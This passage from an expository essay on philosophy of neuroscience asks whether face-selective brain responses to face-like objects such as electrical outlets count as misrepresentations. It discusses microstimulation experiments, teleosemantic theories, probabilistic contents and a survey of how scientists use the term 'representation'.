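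A classifier's errors also need not be the brain's errors, since it may mislabel something the person saw correctly or correctly label something the person got wrong. Gessell and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog" and separates them by whether an animal seems aloof or friendly. It will label a teddy bear "dog" with great confidence, because that is the better of its two options. For the same reason, a classifier trained only on faces and houses might label an outlet a face, but we would learn nothing from that about how the brain treats outlets.

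Researchers could instead look at trials on which people themselves make mistakes. If someone calls a dog a cat, and their brain activity resembles the usual activity for cats, the brain and not just the classifier seems to have misclassified the dog. Gessell and colleagues find this idea intriguing but doubt that it will help much, because people also give wrong answers when they are tired or press the wrong button. Even a clear result would not show whether the pattern means "cat" or something else that goes with cats.

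### Changing the activity

Researchers can show that the brain uses a response by changing the response directly and observing the effects. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* calls a response "functional" if later processes get their information about a feature from it. This is a claim about causes, so mutual information can't establish it. Suppose some neurons help a person decide whether an apple is ripe, and their activity spills over into a neighbouring area that has nothing to do with the decision. The activity there will carry information about the apple and predict whether the person eats it, but silencing that area would not change the decision.

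The best-known experiments of this kind concern MT. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes the task: a monkey watches a field of moving dots, judges their overall direction, and reports it by looking towards one of the targets on the screen. It gets a drink if it is right. Experimenters make the judgement harder by reducing the share of dots that move in a consistent direction. MT contains clusters of neurons that fire more for one direction and less for its opposite. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, passed a weak current through an electrode in such a cluster while monkeys watched the dots. The stimulation biased the monkeys' reports towards the cluster's preferred direction. Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, trained monkeys on displays with barely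 detectable motion, where a small change in the neural signal is most likely to affect the answer.

A monkey that must choose between two directions might be guessing with a bias. In a later version of the task, monkeys could report whatever direction they saw. Baker and colleagues cite this version as evidence that MT activity affects the monkeys' decisions. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* simulates this version on a computer.

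Studies that disrupt MT point to the same conclusion. According to Pohl and colleagues, chemical lesions of MT specifically impaired motion perception in monkeys, and magnetic pulses that suppressed the corresponding area had the same effect in people. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) also found that MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance, and concluded that judgements of direction rely heavily on MT under the conditions of their experiments.

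These experiments come close to deliberately producing a misrepresentation. Suppose the dots drift left, the current excites neurons that respond most strongly to rightward motion, and the monkey looks right and gets no drink. If the activity means "the dots are moving right", it is false, and its content explains why the monkey looked right. Giving it the content "the dots are moving right or there is an electrode" would make it correct, but wouldn't explain what the monkey did.

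The same research shows that responses carrying information about direction don't all count equally towards the decision. Many neurons in MT are also tuned to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that gives a sense of depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys, and found that the effect on judgements of direction depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to disparity. Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How Is a Sensory Map Read Out?*, used stimulation and eye movements to compare possible rules for how the brain combines the activity of many such neurons. If the dots move up and the electrode excites neurons for rightward motion, a rule that averages the two signals gives a diagonal, while a rule that follows the stronger signal gives either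 up or right. So the same pattern in MT could lead to different mistakes depending on the rule.

### Stimulating and damaging face areas

Researchers can do similar experiments on face areas in people who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-selective sites in one patient, who then saw illusory faces, or "facephenes". Discover's *Facephenes brain stimulation creates phantasmal faces* explains that earlier work had shown that disrupting the FFA impairs face perception, and that this case suggested activating it can be enough to make someone see a face. But a patient studied by Parvizi and colleagues in 2012 had reported only that real faces became distorted. Schalk and colleagues say that the earlier study didn't systematically test what happened when the patient looked at other things,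 and people may also differ.

*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites. Stimulating one of them distorted how he saw his own face in a mirror and a cartoon face on paper. He said that one eye "became someone else's" and that the face "wiggled a little bit". When his eyes were closed, the stimulation made him see a face. Stimulating the other two sites, about a centimetre away, produced neither effect. So sites with a similar preference for faces can differ in how stimulating them affects perception. The brain may still use the other two sites, since the current may have missed the relevant cells or had effects that the patient didn't notice.

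Seeing a face with closed eyes is a good candidate for an error, because nothing is in view for the activity to represent correctly. The case is less helpful for deciding whether the activity represents "face" or "face-like thing", because the illusory face was neither a real face nor an object that looked like one, and stimulation affected the drawing as well as the mirror image.

We can learn more about what the activity is for from lesions. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the FFA impairs the recognition of faces (prosopagnosia) while sparing other visual abilities. This suggests that recognising people is among the region's tasks. If so, it gives some support to the view that the response has the content "face", and that the response to an outlet is an error. But natural lesions rarely keep to one region, and they often cut the fibres that connect it to others. In their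 review *Progress in perceptual research*, Albonico and Barton (2019) treat it as an open question whether people with prosopagnosia also have trouble with other objects. The FFA also isn't sufficient for recognition. In *Evidence for Individual Face Discrimination in Non-Face Selective Areas*, Dricot, Sorger and colleagues (2008) examined a patient who couldn't recognise faces. The damage in her right hemisphere had spared the FFA but destroyed another face-selective region, the occipital face area.

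A brain can also contain information about faces that is of little use to the person. In *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia*, Fox, Iaria and colleagues (2013) scanned three people who had lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. A region that distinguishes individuals responds less when the same face appears twice in a row, and its response recovers when a different face follows. In all three patients, some surviving face-selective regions still responded to a change of person in this way. Their trouble recognising people may therefore come from an accurate signal that is too weak or doesn't reach the parts of the brain that would use it, rather than from a false one.

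### Prism glasses

Sometimes the brain uses an accurate signal in the wrong way, as when someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the left for a cup on the right. If *x* is the cup's distance to the right of the person's nose, the glasses make the visual system receive −*x*. A cup 20 centimetres to the right therefore gives a signal of −20. If the brain reversed the sign, it would send the hand to the cup, but it still treats −20 as "20 centimetres to the left".

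Baker and colleagues call this "misuse". The information about the cup is relevant and in a usable form, but something goes wrong between the signal and the movement of the hand. They call misuse another kind of misrepresentation, which leaves it unclear whether the signal itself is false.

The answer seems to depend on how the signal got its content. On a theory like Shea's, −20 still means that the cup is on the left when the glasses first go on, because its correlation with a cup on the left explained successful reaching before then. The signal is therefore false. If the person then learns to reach correctly, feedback will have stabilised a new use, and −20 will come to mean that the cup is on the right. The same signal, caused by the same cup, will now be true because its reader has changed. But someone who cares only about what an ideal reader could learn from the signal would say that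 it was accurate all along.

With the glasses, reversing a single sign is enough, whereas in the two-neuron example no amount of training would let a linear reader accept both faces and reject the outlet. Baker and colleagues conclude that to explain an error, we have to know how a state affects later processing as well as how the state itself can go wrong.

### A network that almost gets it right

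Researchers can record and change every unit in an artificial network, which allows experiments that would be impossible in a brain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses such networks to examine what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation, and therefore when one of its internal states could be wrong.

The example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces would get the answer "yes", as would two pairs of mismatched things. A simple circuit can do this:

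1. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
3. The output C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A network implements this circuit if there is a suitable way of translating the network's states into the circuit's states, so that changing the network has the same result as making the corresponding change to the circuit. In symbols,

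*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎),

where *L*ᵢ is the network after a change *i*, *H*ω₍ᵢ₎ is the circuit after the corresponding change, "Run" gives the states that result, and *τ* translates the network's states into the circuit's. The requirement covers what would happen under interventions, so it is much stricter than being able to decode B₁ and B₂ from the network. It also rules out a part of the network that merely mirrors B₂ without affecting the output.

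*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent that thing. B₂ meets all three. If the second pair is two smiling faces and a researcher forces B₂ to 0, B₂ wrongly represents the faces as having different expressions, and the output will be wrong unless B₁ is wrong too.

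Networks that learn the task from examples can implement this circuit, but they don't assign B₁ to some units and B₂ to others. The researchers found the two variables only after rotating the axes of the activity space, so that each variable corresponded to a weighted combination of many units. This is another case in which a population has content that no single cell has.

Suppose that a network behaves like the circuit except with one pair of things, say a particular clock and plate. They don't match, but they put the network into the state that normally goes with a match, and it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the clock and the plate as the same, and that this explains its answer.

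Strictly speaking, however, the network implements a slightly different circuit, in which B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches or consists of that clock and that plate. On this description, the network works as it should and nothing in it is false. The disjunction problem has come back, even though we know everything about the network's causes and effects. To find an error, we have to prefer a description that fits the network less exactly.

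The paper gives some reasons why we might count the odd answer as an error. The larger system might tend to correct it, so that the simple circuit is a kind of ideal towards which the network moves. The simple circuit might also be a better guide to what the network will do in future. Correction seems the stronger reason, because it is a fact about the system and not about our preferences. Simplicity could easily count against calling the response an error. If a network responded to every picture with two dark spots above a third, "two dark spots above a third" would be both simpler and more exact than "face", and by that description its response to an outlet would be correct.

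## Is a response to a face-like object an error or a correct response to something broader?

One can put the case for calling the brain's face response to an electrical outlet an error as a short argument:

1. The outlet produces a response of the type that faces normally produce.
2. In the task that the brain is performing, responses of this type have the function of signalling that a face is present.
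3. The outlet is not a face.
4. Therefore, the response misrepresents the outlet.

The argument relies on the assumption that a response with the function of signalling something has that thing as its content. Most theories based on function or task include some version of this assumption. Anyone who accepts it but thinks the response is correct has to reject one of the first three premises.

### Is it the same type of response?

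In both people and macaques, the response to a face-like object starts out much like the response to a face, then seems to diverge. The first premise is therefore more plausible for the early part of the response than for the whole response.

Even the early responses differ in strength. If a later stage applies a threshold and the response to the outlet falls below it, the first premise is false. The brain then hasn't signalled a face, just as a smoke alarm hasn't given a false alarm if it stays silent when a little steam reaches its sensor. But that doesn't make the response a correct signal of something broader.

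Some of the response to face-like objects may also have little to do with faces. Sharma and colleagues recorded from 16 sites in the anterior part of macaque IT that responded less to faces than to other objects. These sites still responded more strongly to face-like objects than to matching objects without a visible face, with an average d′ of 0.3, compared with 0.53 at the face-selective sites. So a stronger response to face-like objects isn't enough to classify it with responses to faces.

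### Is its function to signal faces?

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and recordings provide only indirect evidence about it. If the task is to recognise people, as the effects of damage to the FFA suggest, the premise looks right.

The way the response develops gives some further support to the view that it is for faces. Sharma and colleagues report that in earlier work from their laboratory, monkeys that saw no faces in their first year did not develop face-selective regions in IT. Two monkeys raised this way took part in the new study after more than two years of seeing faces, and their recording sites were about as face-selective as those of the other monkeys. The deprived monkeys had presumably seen plenty of round objects and dark spots in their first year, so the response seems to need faces to develop normally. However, it could need faces to develop without being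 for faces.

Other evidence suggests that face-selective neurons have a broader function. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating these neurons in IT also affected how monkeys perceived things other than faces. If the brain regularly uses the neurons to perceive other objects, signalling faces may be only part of their function. But stimulation can also disturb a process to which the neurons normally contribute nothing useful, so these experiments don't settle the question either.

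### Is the outlet really not a face?

The third premise seems too obvious to test, but the argument works only if "face" means the same thing in the second and third premises. We can count responses to photographs of faces as correct only if we read the second premise as saying that the function is to signal a face or a picture of one.

The outlet is not a picture of a face, because nobody meant its slots to depict eyes. But if a photograph counts only because it has the visual layout of a face, the outlet should count too, which casts doubt on the third premise. A safer reason to count photographs is that people recognise their friends in them, but that reason comes from the task, so the third premise is only as secure as the second.

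### Three other contents

People who reject the second premise might say that the response represents a visual feature, a context in which faces occur, or the probability that a face is present.

Sharma and colleagues favour the first of these, concluding that face cells encode local features of objects, especially the parts that look like eyes when the object is whole. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports a similar result for real faces. The experimenters made realistic pictures of macaques in which they swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals. Neurons in two anterior face patches, which researchers think encode who a face belongs to, responded mainly to local facial features and showed little selectivity for combinations of them. Together, such neurons might still represent a particular face, even if each represents only a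 feature.

The second possibility comes from the finding that face cells respond to the place where a face ought to be. Arcaro and colleagues also mention the third, suggesting that experience could build an expectation of a face, or a higher probability of one, into the cells' inputs.

If representing something only means carrying information about it, a response can represent both faces and something broader. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. On this view, the cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once. We have to choose between these contents only when we ask what must be true for the response to be correct.

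The table gives the answers for four things that might set off a face response. Bardon and colleagues note that face neurons respond to some extent to clocks, fruit and single eyes. Arcaro and colleagues found responses in the two cases that involve bodies.

| Content | Face-like outlet | Clock | Face hidden by a bag, above a visible body | Empty space above a headless body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
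| "Face" | Error | Error | Correct | Error |
| "Face-like thing" | Correct | Error, unless it looks like a face | Error | Error |
| "Rounded, eye-like shape" | Correct | Correct | Error | Error |
| "Place where a face ought to be" | Error | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Probability that a face is present | Correct if it signals a low probability | Correct if it signals a low probability | Correct if it signals a high probability | Correct if it signals a low probability |

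Broadening the content from "face" to a visual feature makes the responses to the outlet and the clock correct, but it makes the response to the hidden face incorrect, because the bag covers the eyes and has no eye-like shapes. Face cells would therefore still make mistakes if their responses represented visual features. We could add "or a place above a body" to the content, but adding alternatives in this way causes the disjunction problem, and nothing would stop us from adding more.

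The content best attributed to a response may also differ between face patches. In the posterior patch, PL, Arcaro and colleagues found stronger responses to faces hidden behind objects than to the rest of the picture. The effects of masks and of objects pasted on top of bodies were not statistically significant there, but all these effects were significant in the middle patch, ML. A visual feature is therefore a more plausible content for PL responses than for ML responses.

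The last column separates "face" from "place where a face ought to be". Arcaro and colleagues found that cells in ML respond to the area above a body even when there is no object there and nothing in the picture looks like a face. This response is false if it means "face" but correct if it means "place where a face ought to be". A monkey presumably benefits from such a signal because there usually is a face in that place, and the monkey can look at it. On a theory like Shea's, this favours "face", since the connection with faces explains the benefit more directly.

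### Weighing up the evidence for a face

In Arcaro and colleagues' experiments, adding a body strengthened the response to a face-shaped patch of random pixels and to the outline of a face, but did not change the response to an actual face. The probability reading would explain this difference.

To see why a cell that signals probability might behave like this, suppose that a place in a scene has a 1% chance of containing a face if there is no body below it, and a 90% chance if there is. The odds are then 1 to 99 without the body and 9 to 1 with it. The rule for updating on new evidence is

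odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | face) / P(evidence | no face).

A patch of random pixels might be equally likely whether or not a face is there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a face don't change. An image that clearly looks like a face might be 10,000 times as likely when there is a face as when there isn't.

| | No body below | Body below |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of random pixels | 1% | 90% |
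| Clear view of a face | 99.0% | 99.999% |

The body changes the probability a lot when the evidence is ambiguous, and hardly at all when the face is clearly visible. The numbers are invented, but Arcaro and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They also found that turning the picture upside down greatly reduced the response to a patch of random pixels on a body, but changed the response to a real face on a body only briefly. This fits too, if monkeys have seldom seen upside-down bodies.

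A simpler explanation, though, is that the response to a clear face is already near its maximum. Other findings don't fit the probability reading. The cells respond to a headless body on a plain white background, even though there is visibly no face above it and a good estimate of the probability would be close to zero. One of Bardon and colleagues' synthetic images also drove a face cell more than twice as strongly as human faces did. If firing rate stood for probability, this would mean that the image was much more likely to be a face than the actual faces were. At best, then, the cells signal probability only roughly, or only in ordinary conditions.

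### A false alarm from a healthy animal

Shea distinguishes misrepresentation from malfunction, so on his view a brain region could repeatedly misrepresent outlets without malfunctioning. He says that critics have accused teleosemantics of confusing the two, and that his separating them is the source of a disagreement with Karen Neander, who discussed how they are related in a 1995 paper.

The costs of different mistakes can even make frequent misrepresentation part of how a healthy system works. Suppose an animal loses 100 units of some benefit if it fails to flee from a predator, and 1 unit if it flees when there is no predator. Let *p* be the chance that a predator is present. Staying costs 100*p* on average. Fleeing costs 1 − *p*, because the flight is wasted only if there is no predator. Fleeing is therefore better when

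1 − *p* < 100*p*,

which means when *p* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

Now suppose that the animal sees 1,000 shadows, that predators cast 20 of them, and that it can't tell these from the rest. The chance of a predator is 2% each time, so the animal should always flee:

| What the animal does | Predators missed | Needless flights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flees from every shadow | 0 | 980 | 980 |
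| Flees from half of them, at random | 10 | 490 | 1,490 |
| Never flees | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the alarm that makes the first animal flee means "there is a predator", 98% of its alarms are false. An animal that ignored half the shadows would raise half as many false alarms, but would be worse off. Nothing in the first animal is broken, and natural selection would favour it over the other two.

Shea accepts this consequence. Citing the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, he says that selection or learning may tune a system to represent that something is the case whenever it might be. The animal will then often misrepresent the world while working as it evolved to. The broad tuning that Wardle and colleagues suggest for the brain's face detector could cause such mistakes.

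### Does the alarm mean "at least a 1% chance"?

Giving the alarm a weaker content would avoid attributing all these errors to the animal. If it means "there is at least a 1% chance of a predator", all 1,000 alarms are correct, since the chance was 2% each time. The alarm could still be false if it went off at something much less likely to come from a predator, such as a movement like a falling leaf's that has a one in 10,000 chance of coming from one.

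This reading needs a justification, because one can make almost any false alarm true by weakening what it means. Only escapes from real predators explain why the alarm evolved, so the fact that fleeing makes sense when the chance of a predator is above 1% isn't enough to justify the reading. This is why Shea says that the animal misrepresents, rather than that it correctly represents that a predator might be present.

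The alarm would more plausibly represent a probability if the animal used it as an estimate. Suppose the animal is eating something scarce, so that a needless flight loses it 5 units instead of 1. Fleeing is now worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the animal should stay when the chance is 2%. If an internal state were the same in both situations, but the animal fled in one and kept eating in the other, that state would be a good candidate for representing a 2% chance, which the animal weighs against what it would lose by fleeing. The case would be stronger still if the state also rose and fell with the evidence and combined different pieces of evidence roughly as the formula for updating odds requires, but an alarm that always makes the animal run does none of these things.

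Any particular shadow either comes from a predator or doesn't, so the 2% is the share of shadows of a certain kind that come from predators, and we would also have to say which kind. The share might be 30% among large shadows that move quickly and close to zero among small ones. If the kind is "whatever sets off the alarm", then the alarm can't be wrong, because it signals the share of its triggers that come from predators, whatever that share is.

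The same problem arises for faces. In the example of 1,000 looks, five out of six responses were to faces. If the response's content is "there is an 83% chance of a face", it is correct every time, including when an outlet causes it. But someone standing in front of the outlet in good light has enough visual information to know that the chance of a face is practically zero. The 83% figure is therefore accurate given the few features that the cells detect, but far too high given everything the eye takes in. A defender of the probability reading has to say which information the probability should be based on, and why.

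Probabilistic contents also change what counts as an error. One dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who says there is an 83% chance of rain, but a record of dry weather on half the days with that forecast would. Similarly, a response to a single outlet couldn't show that an 83% signal was wrong. We would have to look at many such responses and check whether about five in six were to faces. That is a sensible way to judge an estimate, but it abandons the original idea that the brain gets this particular outlet wrong.

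### Systematic misrepresentation

A system that makes the same mistake every time is hard to distinguish from one that is doing something else correctly. Shea gives the example of a guided missile that misrepresents its own location and so always lands a kilometre north of its target. If we looked only at where it reliably lands, we would conclude that it was hitting what it aimed at.

Shea also imagines a machine that catches falling objects, and another that reliably misses them. A small accidental change could turn the first into the second. If success were whatever a system now does reliably, the altered machine would be succeeding at missing. Shea thinks this is wrong, and that the machine misrepresents where the object is going if it has benefited from catches in the past. So the fact that healthy brains reliably respond to outlets is no reason to think these responses are correct.

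Basing content on function can also make an apparent systematic error count as correct. In 1993, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a creature that always represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. It therefore runs faster and is more likely to survive. This seems to be a misrepresentation that selection favours. But Shea's and Millikan's theories both imply that the state means "30 feet", and so is correct, if the creature uses it only to run away. This is because running at that speed was the best response to predators at that distance.

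The same reasoning doesn't make a false alarm correct. In Peacocke's case, a distance of 30 feet is present every time the behaviour helps, and it explains why the behaviour helps. In the alarm case, fleeing helps only when there is a predator. Needless flights are a disadvantage, outweighed by the benefit of escaping real predators. So selection for a response doesn't make every use of it correct, but it tends to make the content match the conditions in which the response helps.

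Peacocke's creature could misrepresent the distance if it also used the state for something else. Peacocke supposes that it throws a stone at the predator, aiming 20 feet away. If throwing fixed the content, the state would mean "20 feet", and using the same state to run faster would be a useful trick. Shea accepts that such cases are possible in principle, but doubts that the two behaviours would evolve at the same time. He expects one of them to fall outside the pattern that selection favoured. He thinks this sort of error is more likely in human beliefs, because people act on their beliefs in many ways and also report them in words. For example, people tend to overestimate how much their actions achieve, and people with clinical depression typically do so less.

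Face responses may be more like the stone-throwing creature's if the same response both turns a person towards a possible face and helps them work out whose face it is. If the response's role in recognition determines its content, the brain systematically misrepresents electrical outlets as faces because doing so helps the person notice other people.

Shea compares the creature with a person whose beliefs we know only from their choices. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's choices obey certain basic principles, we can work out from them how probable the person thinks various things are. By this method, the person can't be systematically wrong about their own degrees of belief, because different choices would imply different beliefs. Similarly, if we work out what an alarm means by asking when it would be reasonable to flee, we will always find a probability that makes fleeing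 reasonable if we can choose it afterwards.

### Does the brain have to detect the error?

Like Wu, Bielecka and Marcinów (2017) require a system to detect its own errors. In *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, they follow Mark Bickhard in holding that only an organism that can detect its misrepresentations has representations at all. On Bickhard's theory, a representation supports anticipations about what will happen if the organism acts in a certain way. A frog that mistakes a bumblebee for a fly and snaps at it might find that it tastes sour. The frog's anticipation fails, and it can learn from the failure.

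Bielecka and Marcinów think that failed actions are an unreliable test of whether a representation was correct. If a bird eats the fly just before the frog's tongue arrives, the frog's action fails although its representation was correct. The frog would do better to ignore the failure and snap at the next fly. They propose instead that the system checks whether two pieces of information are consistent. If they conflict, it can reject the less reliable one. In their simplified example, a frog hears a fly but sees a bumblebee, and relies on its eyes.

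Bielecka and Marcinów don't require an organism to detect every error. An animal with a persistent delusion, such as a dog that keeps hallucinating a fly, may have lost the ability to correct it. If representation required a working ability to detect errors, the delusion couldn't be a misrepresentation. They argue that the dog's mechanism for detecting errors still has that function, even if it no longer performs it, because it evolved to do so.

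Someone may see a face in an outlet, know that it is an outlet, and plug in a lamp. Judged by the success of their actions, they made no error, because they relied on the information that it was an outlet and the lamp came on. There may still be an error if we judge by consistency. If one state in the brain means "face" and another means "outlet", the two conflict, and touch, memory and the object's position on the wall all support "outlet". The shift that Wardle and colleagues found after about a quarter of a second could be the result of the brain resolving this conflict.

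But people can go on seeing the face after they have recognised the outlet. If this is an error, the brain detects it without getting rid of it. Bielecka and Marcinów allow for that possibility. One of their examples is Gus, a polar bear in New York's Central Park Zoo who spent 80% of his waking hours swimming in figures of eight. They suppose, for illustration, that he represented his swimming as a way of escaping and had information that he was still in the zoo, but could not stop.

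A more serious difficulty is that two states conflict only if their contents do. If the face response means "face-like thing", it is consistent with "outlet", so there is no conflict to detect. The test therefore seems to need the content it was supposed to help us find. Bielecka and Marcinów say that the comparison uses only structural information, which requires no interpretation. Perhaps the brain could register a mismatch between two states because they rarely occur together. But when a person looks at a blue banana, the states for the colour and the fruit may also be ones that rarely occur together, and neither is false.

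### Failed expectations

Piccinini's link between misrepresentation and prediction suggests another test, on which a state is wrong if the expectations it supports turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone sees a shape on the far wall of a dark room, and it triggers their face response. If they expect to see a person when they turn on the light, but they see an outlet, their expectation was wrong, however we describe the response. If they expect a person about half the time and an outlet the other half, "face or outlet" is a fair description of what the response means to them, and seeing an outlet doesn't show that they were wrong. This test gives us a reason to prefer one content to another, which a list of the things that trigger the response does not.

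The person plugging in the lamp doesn't expect the outlet to blink or look back at them. Nothing they expect turns out to be false, so on this proposal they aren't making a mistake. Their visual system might still be making one, though. The early response might prepare later stages to pick out the details of an individual face, and those stages would then be prepared for details that the outlet doesn't have. This could all happen within a quarter of a second, before the person had formed any view about it.

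The recordings are compatible with this but don't establish it. The responses to faces and to face-like objects could diverge because the brain predicted a face and registered that the prediction had failed, or because the later stages respond to features that faces have and outlets don't. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to find activity that occurs when an expected face fails to appear, and show that an outlet produces it too.

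The proposal also has to deal with expectations that nobody tests. A passenger on a bus may take a mannequin in a shop window for a person and never see it again. None of their expectations has failed, but they were surely mistaken. We can say that their expectations would have failed if they had got off the bus and spoken to the mannequin. For the outlet, we similarly need to know what the early face response would lead the rest of the brain to expect if nothing else in view identified the object as an outlet. We can't learn this from a person's calm in front of a well-lit outlet, because by then they have plenty of other information.

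## Is the error in the brain or in the scientist's description?

Philosophers who ask whether the FFA misrepresents an outlet usually assume there is a fact about what its activity represents. But "represents" may only be a convenient word scientists use to describe brain activity. The error would then be in the description, and a different description could remove it. We can get some evidence about which view is right from how neuroscientists use the word and whether they think brain activity can misrepresent anything.

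### A survey about faces and a house

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) described recordings of brain activity to researchers, such as an area's response to pictures of faces. They asked how far the researchers agreed with six descriptions of the response, rather than asking them to define representation. Three of the descriptions treat the response as standing for something (it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it). Two are causal (the brain responds to the stimulus, or processes it). The sixth is that the response carries information about the stimulus. Researchers answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree").

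The researchers sent 14,338 emails, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A very large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

In Study 4, a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would, on average, be willing to say that the brain misrepresents in such a case, but the average answers of neuroscientists and psychologists were on the "disagree" side of the scale. Philosophers were more willing than the scientists to call the response an error, though this doesn't mean that most of them did.

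In Study 3, which looked at function, some participants learned only that an area's activity was correlated with faces, while others also saw evidence that the area was part of a larger network involved in recognising them. The extra evidence made no detectable difference to whether people said that the area represents faces. In Study 1, it also made no detectable difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area. In Study 2, psychologists were less willing to say "represents" if the area responded to houses as well as faces, but the effect on neuroscientists was too small to be significant.

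In the first three studies, scientists readily said that the brain responds to a face or processes it. But when asked whether the brain represents the face, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the average didn't come from an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

### What the answers show

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be so imprecise that scientists don't distinguish representations from natural signs, like smoke, which cannot be wrong. They put this more strongly in an earlier preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), which describes scientists' use of the concept as unclear and confused. They think this imprecision does practical harm. For example, some researchers have found that motor areas become active when people think about certain concepts,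 and count this activity as part of how the brain represents those concepts. Critics say it is a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle this without a clearer idea of what makes activity a representation.

They suggest that science should either reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. Reforming it would mean specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents, and how the brain must use it. Eliminating it would mean describing the brain only in causal and informational terms, which neuroscientists are already willing to do.

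But there are other ways to explain the answers to Study 4. The area responded to a house only once, which looks like noise. A scientist could reasonably refuse to call noise a misrepresentation while accepting that a region misrepresents face-like outlets if it responds to them every time. The scientists also seem to have been reluctant to find an error under any description, not just to say "misrepresents". The choice among the six descriptions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers in the first three studies, but only 2% in Study 4, which asked about error.

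Participants also weren't told what the response was for. Many philosophers would say that without a selected function or a task, there is no basis for calling the response an error. Study 3 doesn't supply either, because it used Cummins's notion of function, which doesn't depend on history. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the philosopher Ben Baker suggests two further versions, one in which the activity plays a role in a small process found in only one species, and one in which it belongs to a large, evolutionarily old process. If scientists care about functions related to survival and reproduction, their answers to the two should differ. Baker takes the results of Study 4 as evidence that scientists are less willing than philosophers to attribute error to brain activity. He still hopes to reform the concept by reserving "representation" for cases with evidence of more than a causal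 role.

A stricter test would describe someone who sees an outlet in a dark hallway. Their face area responds as it does to a person's face, later areas use that response to begin identifying who is there, and the viewer says hello. If neuroscientists still denied that anything in the brain had misrepresented the outlet, Favela and Machery's conclusion would be much stronger.

In a commentary with the same title as the survey, Richmond (2023) accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity counts as representation. He denies that this makes the concept defective, because scientific concepts have uses besides sorting things into kinds. Researchers study misinformation as if it were a virus, for example, and engineers model traffic with fluid mechanics. A survey asking traffic engineers whether traffic is a fluid would presumably get uncertain answers, but it wouldn't show whether the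 comparison helps them predict jams. Richmond would prefer experiments like those of the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who studied how people use the concept of function, such as what they predict about a thing after learning its function. A similar experiment could give one group of scientists a representational description of some brain activity and another group a causal description, then compare their predictions.

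In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the imprecision. They say the purpose of the concept is to explain how nervous systems achieve things like perception and memory, and nobody yet knows what form successful explanations will take. The relevant neural property might be the firing of single neurons, a pattern across a network or something else, so a strict definition now could exclude the right answer. This is a good reason not to define "representation" too early, but it doesn't help anyone decide about the outlet in the meantime.

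### The 2025 exchange

Favela and Machery later wrote *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*, to which Egan, Cao and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied. All five discussed it in June 2025 on the podcast Brain Inspired, and the transcript is Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*

The later paper gives more weight to understanding why an unclear concept is so useful, as an alternative to reforming or eliminating it. "Gene" may be a similar case. Molecular and behavioural biologists mean somewhat different things by it, and a loose sense of the word may help them talk to each other. Favela and Machery don't entirely agree about what to do next. Favela would like to get rid of "representation" altogether. Machery used to favour reforming concepts but has become sceptical, because scientists tend to ignore a philosopher's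 proposed definition or soon change it.

Krakauer thinks mental representations are real, and that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone, because diseases such as Alzheimer's take them away. But he doesn't think neurons represent things just because their activity carries information about them. Charles Sherrington had little use for the word "represent" when he studied the stretch reflex. Researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a decision are likely to say that the neurons represent the decision. According to Krakauer, the kind of evidence is the same in both cases, and the word seems appropriate in the second only because the task is more cognitive.

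Krakauer holds that representation happens at a conscious moment of use. He denies that even a memory is a representation while nobody is recalling it. Machery objected that a map of Paris buried in his garden is still a map of Paris. Krakauer's view seems to imply that a person who sees a face in an outlet may be representing a face, but that their FFA activity cannot be right or wrong. The early response, 160 milliseconds after the outlet appears, would then be a cause of any mistake the person makes, but not itself a mistake.

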